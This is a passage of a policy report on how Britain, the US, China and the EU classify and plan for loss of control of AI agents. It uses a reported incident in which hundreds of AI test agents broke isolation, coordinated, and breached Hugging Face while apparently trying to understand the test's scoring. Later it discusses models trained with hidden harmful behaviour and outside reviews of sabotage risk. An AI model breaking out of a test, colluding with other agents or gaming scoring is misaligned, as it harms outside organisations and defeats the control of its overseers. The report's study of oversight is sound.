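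The classification also determines what evidence officials look for. An assessor who treats loss of control as an attack would look for hostile intent, and could see no danger in an AI system that may do great damage while pursuing a harmless goal.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI *agents*, systems that carry out a series of actions on their own. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data, and gained access to the live database it uses to run its services.

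Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an inquiry that month, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack. METR thought they had mainly been trying to understand how the test's scoring worked.

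The British government published its new register on 14 July, the day after the attack ended. If Hugging Face had been a British company, officials using the register during the following week would have seen a break-in with no known culprit. Most cyber attacks look like that at first, so officials would reasonably have treated it as one. The main alternative would have been the entry on digital resilience failure, but that covers breakdowns such as a faulty update, which don't involve attempts to get into other companies' computers.

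It would have been easy to mistake the loss of control for a cyber attack, and failing to correct the mistake would have hampered the response. Investigators of a cyber attack look for a culprit and advise the victim to improve its defences. After a loss of control, they would also need to find out why the developer's safeguards had failed, whether copies of the agents were still running, and whether other companies were about to repeat the test. Treating the event as a cyber attack also affects who must report it. Polo warned that Britain's proposed reporting rules might apply only to the "victims", the operators of essential services, and not to AI companies.

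British ministers have already treated one such incident as a cyber defence problem. In his October speech, Narayan described how an OpenAI agent had breached the Australian government's defences. According to Eastern Eye, he said that Britain's defences would probably be breached too, and that Jarvis, the security minister, would lead a programme to strengthen them. Narayan also addressed the developers, but the programme with a named leader was for strengthening defences.

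The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November may prove equally hard to classify. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested AI tools had enabled it. This assumes that a person was using the tools, which is by far the most likely explanation. But investigators had not established who was responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, and after the events of July they should also check whether any person was responsible.

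Cyber officials sometimes consider misalignment. American, Australian, British and other agencies named it as a concern in joint guidance on AI agents, and advised organisations not to give agents unrestricted access to important systems, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. But a human enemy is easier to plan against. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the country should be ready for an AI-powered attack on its infrastructure within two years, and that China was probably the best equipped to carry one out, as Cyprus Mail reported. The warning is reasonable and may well prove right. It also gives officials with limited time a named rival to study, and nobody has an equally familiar way to study a misaligned system.

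According to UK Parliament, the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to the government on 4 September to ask what reporting requirements covered incidents like the one at Hugging Face, whether they were adequate, and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough.

### A model entry

The register's method could cover loss of control with little change. The entry below is an illustration, and the science department would need to test its figures with experts.

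| Part of the entry | Draft |
|---|---|
| Title | Loss of control of advanced AI agents |
| Type | Acute and non-malicious, over five years |
| Scenario | Several hundred agents leave a developer's test and enter the systems of a cloud company and a hospital supplier. The developer shuts down its own copies, but others keep running elsewhere. Hospitals and payment services work badly for two weeks, and investigators need a month to confirm that no copies remain. |
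| Owner | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Cabinet Office takes charge if several essential services fail. |
| Likelihood | 4 (5 to 25 per cent), with low confidence |
| Impact | 4 (significant) |
| Linked scenario | Someone deliberately steals or releases such a system. Malicious, over two years. |

The linked scenario deals with the problem of classification. Officials could assess an accident and a deliberate release separately and plan for them together.

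For the likelihood, assessors can't count past disasters of this kind, but they can count smaller incidents and estimate how often one would grow. If agents break into outside organisations n times a year, and a fraction g of those incidents reach the scale of the scenario, the expected number of disasters a year is

n × g

If there are five break-ins a year and one in 250 grows that large, the annual chance is roughly 2 per cent. The figure for n can at least be checked. The Hugging Face attack and the Australian breach both happened in 2026, and ITPro reports that four versions of Anthropic's Claude also breached outside systems. The figure for g is a guess. If only one incident in 2,500 grew that large, the five-year chance would be just under 1 per cent, for a score of 2. If one in 25 did, the chance would be about two in three, for a score of 5. The entry therefore needs a low confidence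 rating, and every near miss that companies report would help assessors narrow the range.

The impact score is based on the register's seven kinds of harm. The scenario might score 4 for essential services and 4 for the economy, with costs in the billions of pounds. It might score 3 for human welfare, with between 41 and 200 deaths, mainly among patients whose treatment was delayed. Security, public behaviour and international relations might each score 3, and the environment 0. Under the 2026 rule, the worst harms determine the overall score, so it would be 4 rather than the average of 2.9. With a likelihood of 4, the entry would be in the same position on the published matrix as severe space weather and digital resilience failure.

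This scenario stops short of human extinction because the method allows only a *plausible* worst case, and experts disagree about whether extinction is plausible. People who fear that AI could end humanity will find it too mild, but it would still be useful. Many of the first steps would be the same, and a government that can't contain several hundred agents is unlikely to do better against a more capable system.

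The entry should also list the capabilities that a response would require. Some are the same as for other digital emergencies, such as hospitals that can work on paper for two weeks. Others are specific to AI:

- developers and operators who must report a suspected loss of control within hours
- specialists on call who can tell an agent's actions from a human hacker's
- a named official with legal power to order a developer or data centre to shut a system down
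- a test for deciding that the incident is over
- contacts in other governments, since the developer and the computers may both be abroad.

The power to shut down an AI system deserves the most attention, because the companies may be foreign and a minister can't create legal authority over them during a crisis. Britain has no law specific to AI, and Narayan noted in October that other countries develop much of the technology Britain depends on. An exercise based on the scenario could show what existing emergency powers allow.

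### The case for leaving AI on the chronic list

The government's argument against putting percentages on chronic risks applies to many of the AI risks in the Chronic Risks Analysis. Biased decisions and lost jobs do not begin on a particular day, and ministers deal with them through ordinary policy. The argument also applies to passive loss of control, in which people gradually stop checking what their systems do.

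Active loss of control can happen within days. The government already lists climate change as a chronic risk and has separate acute entries for heatwaves and floods. It could likewise keep AI on the chronic list as a general pressure and add an acute entry for loss of control of AI agents.

Officials could score AI loss of control even though no such disaster has happened to provide a base rate, because they already estimate risks like that by asking experts. The 2026 register, for example, scores a nuclear miscalculation between other countries, although no such mistake has ever led to a nuclear exchange.

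TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* reports a survey of 272 experts in 37 countries on AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see anonymous summaries of one another's views. The experts judged that, on current trends, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The researchers defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. A 10 per cent chance over five years is about 2.1 per cent a year.

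These numbers need a large discount. People who study AI may overrate its dangers. The categories covered much more than loss of control, and $100 billion is a far lower threshold than a million deaths. The experts may also overrate the likelihood of whatever statement they are asked to judge, as Friedman found officials do. But the register's threshold for entry is only a 1 in 100,000 chance in a year, so a category would still pass even if the experts' figure for it was a hundred times too high.

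The concern extends beyond AI researchers. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, reported on an American survey in which nearly half the respondents were current or former Defense Department employees. The views of dozens of officials can't establish how likely the danger is, but they make it harder to dismiss as a worry only for AI specialists.

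Expert disagreement is a better reason for caution. In January 2026 the House of Lords Library wrote that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control, but disagreed about whether or when they would be able to. The July incidents weaken the claim that they could not yet do so, but don't refute it, because OpenAI regained control of its agents. The directors of the AI Security Institute stressed their uncertainty in November.

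Disagreement among experts should lower the confidence rating and may lower the likelihood estimate, but it doesn't justify omitting the estimate. Suppose nine out of ten experts think the scenario is impossible and the tenth puts its chance at 1 in 1,000 a year. If the Cabinet Office gives their views equal weight, the average is 1 in 10,000 a year, ten times the level needed for an entry. To exclude the risk, officials would have to be almost certain that the tenth expert was wrong.

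The strongest practical objection to adding an entry for AI loss of control comes from the all-hazards approach. Britain already plans for cyber attacks, power cuts and digital failure, and patients need the same care whether a criminal, a faulty update or an AI agent has shut down the hospital's computers. A new entry would also take officials' time, and the register already has 95. The existing entries would be enough if the response required only generators, paper records and spare hospital beds. But they probably don't cover a shutdown order to a foreign AI company or a search for surviving copies of an agent, and planners are unlikely to rehearse either unless a scenario requires it.

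### An owner, a budget, access and a reply

The science department is clearly responsible for studying loss of control, since it keeps the AI Risk Register, funds the research and runs the Central AI Risk Function. Ministers have been less clear about who would manage an emergency. Burnham's Cabinet committee could settle that, and a prime minister can overrule departments that disagree. But the committee also covers the opportunities of AI, and Burnham himself can't be the official whom hospitals and developers call in an emergency.

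AI risks have more funding than many other hazards. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the American counterpart of the AI Security Institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, which puts the British figure at around $80 million. The latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement did not divide the sum between these purposes, so preparations for loss of control could receive a large share of it or almost none. Listing loss of control as an acute risk would not bring more money, but the entry's list of missing capabilities would give the department something specific to ask the Treasury for.

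Access to the prime minister is the strongest part of the present arrangement. The institute's directors wrote to him, and within a day he had quoted their warning to Parliament and published the letter. Few contrary papers from Israel's Revision Department were received so well. But the directors owe this reception to Burnham's interest in the subject. In January 2025 the government said it intended to make the institute a statutory body. The law that does this could also guarantee its directors the right to write to the prime minister and publish their advice.

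The duty to reply is the weakest. Ministers must answer MPs' questions, but their answers in February and March 2026 contained little. The proposed cyber security law would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but as of October ministers had not decided whether anyone would have to report a near miss with an AI system. Burnham responded to the institute's letter by choice, and his successor could leave the next one unanswered.

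## AI in the national risk assessments of the United States, China and Europe

Other governments also have to decide where AI belongs among national dangers. US officials have placed it differently in a law on global catastrophes, in plans for a national risk register and in the yearly assessment of foreign threats.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022. The act, now part of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the US Code, defines a *global catastrophic risk* as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide. Its examples include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies".

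The definition covers AI without naming it. The senators behind the bill had spoken of AI being abused, but the definition Congress passed includes the word "accidental", so it also applies to a system that causes a catastrophe nobody intended.

The Secretary of Homeland Security must coordinate an assessment of these dangers with the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and report to four congressional committees. Congress asked for expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, a list of possible dangers, including very unlikely ones, and recommendations for new laws. It also asked for separate estimates of the likelihood and impact of the most worrying dangers, where such estimates were "reasonably feasible and credible".

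A thirty-year period is much better for rare disasters than Britain's five-year one. But after the first report, the secretary only has to produce a new one every ten years, which is reasonable for supervolcanoes but far too slow for AI. Even at the slower of the two rates that Britain's AI Security Institute measured, the length of cyber tasks that AI systems can complete would double fifteen times between reports.

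The act also requires Homeland Security to supplement the government's emergency plans with a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe. Homeland Security and FEMA must lead an exercise to test the strategy. People would need food, shelter and medical care after an AI disaster, but the provisions on assessment and relief do not give any official the power to stop a dangerous AI system or require anyone to reduce the risks in the report.

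An earlier Senate version of the bill would have required the president to set up an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk within 90 days, with the director of national intelligence as a member. The final act dropped the committee. It instead requires Homeland Security to consult a long list of senior officials, from the Treasury to NASA, that does not include the director of national intelligence. The secretary may add other people, so the intelligence agencies could still take part. The omission is nonetheless unfortunate for AI, because a misaligned system may conceal what it is doing, and intelligence officers have more practice dealing with concealment than experts on natural hazards do.

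### RAND's assessment

Homeland Security and FEMA gave the work to a research centre run by RAND. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) studied six dangers in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. They searched databases for unclassified research on each danger, then summarised how likely it is, what its consequences could be and how good the evidence is. Their findings are not official policy and were published after the act's first deadline of December 2023.

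The quality of the evidence varied enormously:

| Danger | Likelihood, according to Willis and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Supervolcanic eruption | about once in 15,000 years |
| Asteroid large enough to devastate the whole world | about once in 10 million years |
| Nuclear war this century | published estimates range from negligible to over 80 per cent |
| Catastrophe involving AI | "deeply uncertain" |

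The American act requires officials to list even dangers as remote as a large asteroid strike, whose likelihood is about a hundredth of Britain's usual threshold for its risk register. But listing AI did not help Congress compare it with the other dangers. Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence about the likelihood or consequences of an AI catastrophe, and little rigorous modelling to use instead.

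They had good reason to be reluctant to give a figure, because readers might have trusted it too much. But they did print a range for nuclear war, even though it is so wide that it gives a planner almost no guidance. British officials would give a danger like this a score with a low confidence rating, which a critic could dispute more easily than the phrase "deeply uncertain".

RAND's assessment is clearer than Britain's Chronic Risks Analysis about the nature of the danger. Willis and colleagues distinguish AI's effects on existing risks, such as pandemics and nuclear war, from "unaligned artificial general intelligence". Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They also list "human disempowerment" among the possible consequences. An official who reads only their summary will learn that AI might be dangerous even if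 no criminal or foreign government misuses it.

Their suggestions for prevention include pausing AI development until safety protocols exist, monitoring systems after release, and keeping the ability to modify a system or return to an earlier version. They suggest nothing for response and recovery, a category they describe as "not applicable" to AI because it is so uncertain how a catastrophe might unfold.

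That was a mistake even in 2024. Planners can decide, without knowing how an AI system will escape, who may order a data centre to shut it down or how a hospital will keep working if its computers fail. After the later break-in at Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI had to contain its agents and Hugging Face had to find out what they had reached, both ordinary tasks of response and recovery.

Willis and colleagues also recommend that governments develop plans once a risk assessment has "adequate evidence" behind it. On its own, this would postpone planning for AI indefinitely, but they also recommend more research and planning that adapts to uncertainties research can't remove. Governments would still have to decide which measures should wait for better evidence.

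Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and credible estimates of its annual chance range from 0.01 to 2 per cent. A measure that reduced this chance by a tenth would prevent an average loss of between $1 million and $200 million a year. Whichever estimate was right, the government should adopt the measure if it cost $500,000 a year and reject it if it cost $300 million. Better evidence about the probability could change the decision only if the measure cost between $1 million and $200 million a year. A list of emergency contacts or a yearly exercise would probably cost less than that, so officials don't need to settle the probability before they start.

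### The American register

In March 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a separate list, the National Risk Register. The White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) gave the national security adviser 240 days, until mid-November, to coordinate its development with the director of the government's budget office and other agencies. The order binds federal agencies, but a later president can revoke it, and it gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court.

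On paper, the American register would have more influence over spending than the British one. Trump wanted its figures to inform federal budget priorities, the work of the intelligence agencies, and investment by states and private companies. An entry in Britain's register has no such link to the budget. But the American order sets aside no money for the risks, and because the register would only inform budget priorities, the budget director could read it and leave every budget unchanged.

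The register would cover "natural and malign risks" to national infrastructure. A hurricane is natural and a cyber attack is malign, but an accidental loss of control of an AI system is neither. Read literally, the phrase would also exclude a dam failure caused by an engineer's mistake. Officials would probably read it more broadly, especially as the order elsewhere refers to "threats and hazards". But they could easily satisfy the literal wording by listing an attack that uses AI, and leave out an AI system that causes damage without an attacker.

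The order also set a 90-day deadline for a national resilience strategy. Trump issued the strategy on 23 June 2026, about a year late, according to the White House's *Presidential Message on National Preparedness Month* (2026). The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) described the register, by then seven months overdue, as something the government intended to implement. There is no sign that the government has published the register since. Officials may have a classified or unfinished version, but the states, companies and citizens who are supposed to use the register under the strategy can't plan with it until they see it.

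FEMA does have a working tool with a similar name, the National Risk Index, but it does not cover AI. It helps communities find out their risk from natural disasters, according to *Disaster Risk*, a report by GAO, the congressional audit office.

The resilience strategy treats AI as something to build and use. It promises to build AI infrastructure faster and recommends "trustworthy" American AI to modernise other systems. It includes no plan for AI systems that stop obeying their operators.

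The strategy also calls for measuring risk through "realistic assessments rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". The British method also excludes highly unlikely extremes. But a danger can look fantastical simply because it has not happened yet. Less than three weeks after Trump issued the strategy, hundreds of AI agents left a test and broke into another company. In June 2026, an official might well have rejected that scenario.

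The strategy also rejects the all-hazards approach. The White House argues that planners have used it to manage isolated emergencies, and that the federal government has ended up paying for routine disasters that states could handle. Under the strategy, the federal government should concentrate on events that no state can manage alone and no private company can coordinate. This supports federal planning for loss of control of AI, because a system running on computers in several states and countries would clearly be such an event.

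Washington has begun to deal with advanced AI in other ways. According to the National Law Review, an executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before developers release them to other trusted partners. The framework is voluntary, and the order states that it is not a permit system. Early access could help officials find dangerous abilities before a wider release. It would be less useful against an incident like the one in July, which began during a developer's own test.

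The same article recommends an "AI risk register", which is a list that a company keeps of its own systems and the people accountable for them. Up-to-date lists could help investigators find where a misbehaving system was running, but they would not help a government rank the danger against a pandemic.

### What the intelligence agencies wrote

Congress requires American intelligence agencies to publish an assessment of worldwide threats each year. The latest (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) came out on 18 March 2026 (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). It mainly covers the most direct and serious threats over the following year.

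AI has its own section under "technological challenges". The agencies write that "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". They add that military and intelligence uses of AI need careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before anyone deploys them widely. These are the section's only two sentences on control, and they don't describe an incident or scenario, estimate a likelihood, or name a responsible agency.

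Six of the section's fifteen sentences are about competition with other countries. The agencies describe China as the most capable competitor and write that it aims to replace the United States as the world leader in AI by 2030. They may be right, but this much attention to competition fits the earlier worry that officers who lack a method for studying misalignment will focus on which rival gets the technology first.

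The one-year focus does not fully explain the difference, because in the same assessment the agencies looked nine years ahead at a danger they knew how to count. They project that the number of missiles able to threaten the American homeland will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035.

A better defence is that foreign intelligence agencies exist to watch foreigners. Some of the companies most likely to lose control of an advanced AI system are American, and the CIA should not spy on them. This is a good reason to give the domestic problem to another department. But the agencies should still assess whether a Chinese laboratory might lose control of its own system, which would be a foreign danger even without hostile intent.

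The agencies warn readers in the foreword against thinking that every problem in the world directly threatens the United States, and against underrating real threats. A challenge unit could apply this advice to the AI section by asking what evidence would show that an AI accident at home was more dangerous than falling behind in an AI race.

### China and the European Union

China's national emergency response plan, revised in February 2025, includes AI security. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the plan jointly, so lower officials have to take it seriously. It is an administrative plan rather than a statute, and ministries and local governments write their own more detailed plans under it.

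The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Translating it as "AI security" can make the plan sound as if it concerns only hackers and other enemies, while "AI safety" can make it sound like a plan for accidents. The word is broad enough to include a system that escapes control, but its use does not prove that officials have prepared for one. It could refer only to measures against fraud, harmful content and cyber attacks.

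In guidance published in 2024, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards warned that AI might become uncontrollable, for example by acquiring outside resources and copying itself. The guidance is not an emergency plan, and a provincial official would still need to know which ministry to call, what counts as an incident and who can order a shutdown.

The European Union announced a preparedness strategy in March 2025. It takes the all-hazards approach that the White House has since rejected, and includes a plan for a joint assessment of risks and threats across the Union. The strategy is a policy statement and does not itself create legal duties for member states. A joint assessment would suit AI because a developer, its data centre and the hospital that depends on its system may be in three countries. But an all-hazards assessment can still omit loss of control over AI, as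 Britain's public register does.

The Union's firmest commitments on the subject are in its AI Act of 2024, which is binding law. Its preamble distinguishes intentional misuse from unintended problems of control, in the same words as the Bletchley declaration. The Act requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale dangers that come from those models' abilities, and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A national risk register instead gives work mainly to the departments and local services that would have to deal with the consequences, so a government could reasonably want both a register and a law of this kind.

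### Who owns the risk, and what follows

| Document | Is AI named? | Is loss of control separate from misuse? | Owner | Required or planned action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US catastrophic risk act, 2022 | Covered by "emerging technologies" | Partly: covers intentional and accidental dangers | Homeland Security and FEMA | A report every ten years, a relief strategy and an exercise |
| RAND assessment, 2024 | Yes | Yes | None, as it is advice | More research, and planning where evidence allows |
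| US register order, 2025 | No | No | National security adviser | A register to inform budgets, with no published edition |
| US threat assessment, 2026 | Yes | Briefly, as a need for human control | None for this risk | None specified for this risk |
| Chinese emergency plan, 2025 | Yes, as AI security | The term could cover both | Central government, with ministries and local authorities | More detailed plans at lower levels |
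| EU AI Act, 2024 | Yes | Yes, in the preamble | The Commission's AI Office, for the most capable general-purpose models | Developers assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents |

The documents that describe AI misalignment most clearly are mostly not the ones that impose the strongest duties. RAND's researchers named misalignment, but they have no authority over government departments. Trump ordered his national security adviser to produce a risk register, but the order does not mention AI. The EU's rules come closest to doing both, though they were written for companies and do not cover what emergency services should do.

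For the United States, the easiest improvement would be to change "natural and malign" to "natural, accidental and malign" before publishing the register. Officials would then have to consider accidents and give a reason if they left out loss of control, but the White House would not have to take a view on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Congress could also ask for an update on AI every year or two, without waiting for the next full report on every catastrophe.

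### A common category for rival states

If China and the United States both listed loss of control over AI in their emergency plans, their officials would have a common name for an event that might otherwise look like an attack. Suppose AI agents operating from Chinese computers disrupted an American port. American officers would reasonably suspect the Chinese government. But if both countries had already planned for escaped systems, a Chinese official could report one without explaining the idea during a crisis, and the Americans would have a procedure for checking the claim.

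They would still have to decide whether to believe it. Suppose American officers think there is a 20 per cent chance that the event is an accident. China would certainly call a real accident an accident, but would also have a 50 per cent chance of saying so after a deliberate attack. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it was an accident, given China's statement, is

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5)

or about 33 per cent. The statement has helped a little, but an attack is still twice as likely.

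Suppose China also hands over the system's activity records and lets the Americans watch the shutdown. If China would always do this after an accident but only 5 per cent of the time after an attack, the chance that the incident was an accident rises to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or about 83 per cent. The figures are invented, but the calculation shows why a shared label has limited value unless it comes with evidence that an attacker would struggle to provide.

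Governments have reasons to withhold that evidence. The records might reveal how a secret model works or which weaknesses it found in the other country's defences. A government might also be embarrassed to admit that it had lost control of the model, particularly if a rival could use the admission to demand restrictions on that government's AI industry.

Reactive devaluation would make this harder. An American official who hears a Chinese warning about a dangerous American model may take it for an attempt to slow the United States down, a Chinese official may react the same way to an American warning, and either could be right. The two governments would therefore do better to agree before any incident on what each would disclose, who would receive it and how the recipient could check it. An entry in each country's emergency plan would give negotiators a starting point and identify the officials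 who should take part.

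## What a challenge unit for AI would do

Suppose an intelligence agency tells the president that a rival state is about six months from building an AI system that would give it a lasting advantage over every other country. The agency concludes that American developers must speed up. Before deciding, the president could ask a challenge unit to argue against this.

Nobody seems to have published a plan for a challenge unit for AI, so we have to infer what it should ask and what powers it would need, mainly from the record of older challenge units and from how outsiders review AI companies' safety claims.

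### Questions about the estimate

The unit could begin by sending the agency a short list:

1. What has anyone observed of the rival's system, apart from what the rival's officials say about it?
2. Who gains if the president believes the estimate, in either country?
3. What would the system do that makes it decisive, and how soon after its completion?
4. What is the evidence that the rival could control it, and that American developers could control theirs?
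5. If neither side could control such a system, what would the winner have won?
6. How would the rival react if American developers sped up?
7. What should the agency expect to see in three months if it is right, and what would change its mind?

Officials also recommend speed when they think the United States is winning. In September 2026 a senior Pentagon official, Cameron Stanley, said that the American technology industry was ahead and would stay ahead, and he rejected a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. In October Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House's new AI task force, said that the country was winning and that rivals would not stop if it slowed down, as MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports. Officials can defend speed whether the country is ahead or behind, since a leader can be overtaken.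 But if no finding about the rival would change their recommendation, it doesn't rest on intelligence about the rival. The unit should ask how long a lead the country would need before it could give up some of it for safety.

Answering the question about control requires evidence that an agency focused on foreign intelligence may not have. Its analysts study foreign laboratories, but the case for speed also depends on how well American companies control their own systems, and the break-in at Hugging Face is relevant to that. If neither country could control the system, finishing first would be no advantage, and speeding up would only make the disaster happen sooner.

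The rival's reaction could make the estimate out of date. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Jim Mitre, a former Pentagon official, warns that an American crash programme might spur China to race, and that a moratorium might let China or another country get ahead and turn the technology into a weapon. He and his colleague Joel Predd identified five national security problems that advanced AI would raise. The agency's advice concentrates on one of these at the expense of the rest, which Mitre wants governments to avoid.

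A rough calculation shows which answers matter most. Assume that the first country to finish decides the outcome, and let q be the chance that the rival is first and u the chance that whoever is first loses control. Count a rival's victory with a controlled system as a loss of 1, and a loss of control as a loss of k. The expected loss is

u × k + (1 − u) × q

Suppose q is 40 per cent and u is 10 per cent at the present pace. Speeding up cuts q to 20 per cent, but both sides then test less carefully and u rises to 20 per cent. The expected loss goes from 0.1k + 0.36 to 0.2k + 0.16, so speeding up is better only if k is less than 2. A president who thinks an uncontrolled system would be ten times as bad as a rival's victory should reject the advice, even if he believes everything the agency told him about the rival.

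### The case for a faster race

A unit with different staff could use the same method to argue for speed. It might say that the rival is reckless and would have a 50 per cent chance of losing control at any pace. If American developers still have a 10 per cent chance at the present pace and 20 per cent if they hurry, the overall chance of a loss of control is 26 per cent at either pace (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 at the present one, and 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 at the faster one). Speeding up would then halve the rival's chance of winning, from 40 to 20 per cent, without making a disaster more likely. If the rival were any more reckless, speeding up would make a disaster less likely, so the argument should interest even a president who cares only about safety.

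The table compares four sets of invented assumptions. Each arrow goes from the present pace to the faster one.

| Assumption | Loss of control | Rival's victory | Speeding up is better if a loss of control is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival close, both sides equally careful | 10% → 20% | 36% → 16% | less than twice as bad as a rival's victory |
| Rival far behind, both sides equally careful | 10% → 20% | 9% → 4% | less than half as bad |
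| Rival close, with a 30% chance of losing control | 18% → 22% | 28% → 14% | less than 3.5 times as bad |
| Rival close, with a 50% chance of losing control | 26% → 26% | 20% → 10% | any amount worse |

The argument for speed depends heavily on how careless the rival is, which officials are likely to misjudge. The fundamental attribution error could lead them to blame a Chinese failure on recklessness and an American one on bad luck. The argument against speed depends on how much haste weakens control, and there is little evidence about that either. An honest unit would tell the president that these are the two estimates to investigate.

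A sponsor could get either answer by choosing the unit's staff, as the sponsors of Team B did in 1976. One precaution would be to make the unit publish its results under the assumptions it likes least. The president could also appoint two groups with opposite instructions, as the CIA's director did over the Syrian reactor.

### Challenging AI companies' safety claims

AI companies already have what they call red teams, but most of these test models for faults. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes how Anthropic's Frontier Red Team ran thousands of tests in October 2024 to find out how good a new model was at dangerous tasks, such as hacking into simulated targets. Such tests can show what a model can do, but somebody still has to judge whether the results together justify a claim that the risk is low. A challenge unit would examine that judgement.

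Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team is the closest thing to a Revision Department inside an AI company. The head of the team calls it a "second line of defense" in a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*. Other employees run the tests and build the safeguards, and then the team looks for flaws in their work. Under the company's policy at the time, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the final decisions about a model. Anthropic had to ask for internal feedback of this kind before they decided, but the team could not block a release.

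The team also builds *model organisms*, named after the animals that biologists use to study human disease. These are misbehaving AI models that researchers either train deliberately or find, in order to study the problem. Reviewers can use them to check a safety argument. If the argument would also pass a model known to be dangerous, it is little evidence of safety. In one study, models with a hidden harmful behaviour kept it through training meant to make them helpful, honest and harmless. A working example is also harder to dismiss than a hypothesis like Colonel Kashi's. However, an artificial example shows only that a failure is possible, and gives little evidence of how often it would arise by accident.

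In October 2025 the company tried a fuller procedure. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of misaligned actions by its deployed models contributing to a catastrophe. The stress-testing team and METR each reviewed the report. Both accepted its estimate of the risk but doubted some of its arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues say the process led them to revise their account of the threats substantially, and it supported changes to training meant to make models' reasoning easier to monitor. They rejected some of the reviewers' concerns and listed possible improvements in an appendix.

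METR had no legal right to any of the evidence, but Anthropic shared a lot of it. METR's review of the pilot (2025) lists internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR also received the stress-testing team's draft review. This probably saved time, but it makes the agreement between the two reviews slightly less impressive, since METR had read the other team's reasoning.

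METR's review of a later report is a better example of effective challenge. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating AI research before automating it completely.

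METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR wrote a second review to cover Anthropic's planned changes to the report. No test of the model could have revealed the mistake in the survey. METR was also free to agree, unlike a devil's advocate, so its agreement gave readers some evidence that the risk was low.

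### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, but the terms that followed differed between the two companies.

According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may question these in public without revealing what the company removed. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio,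 get less information and need approval to publish.

These terms followed a dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports.

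OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to work against their developers and that no model has tried to do so in internal use. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the access falls well short of what Altman promised.

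The evaluators can therefore demand a lot of evidence under their contracts, and they can publish their findings. As reported, neither set of terms requires the company to respond to a finding by a particular date.

### American bodies that study advanced AI

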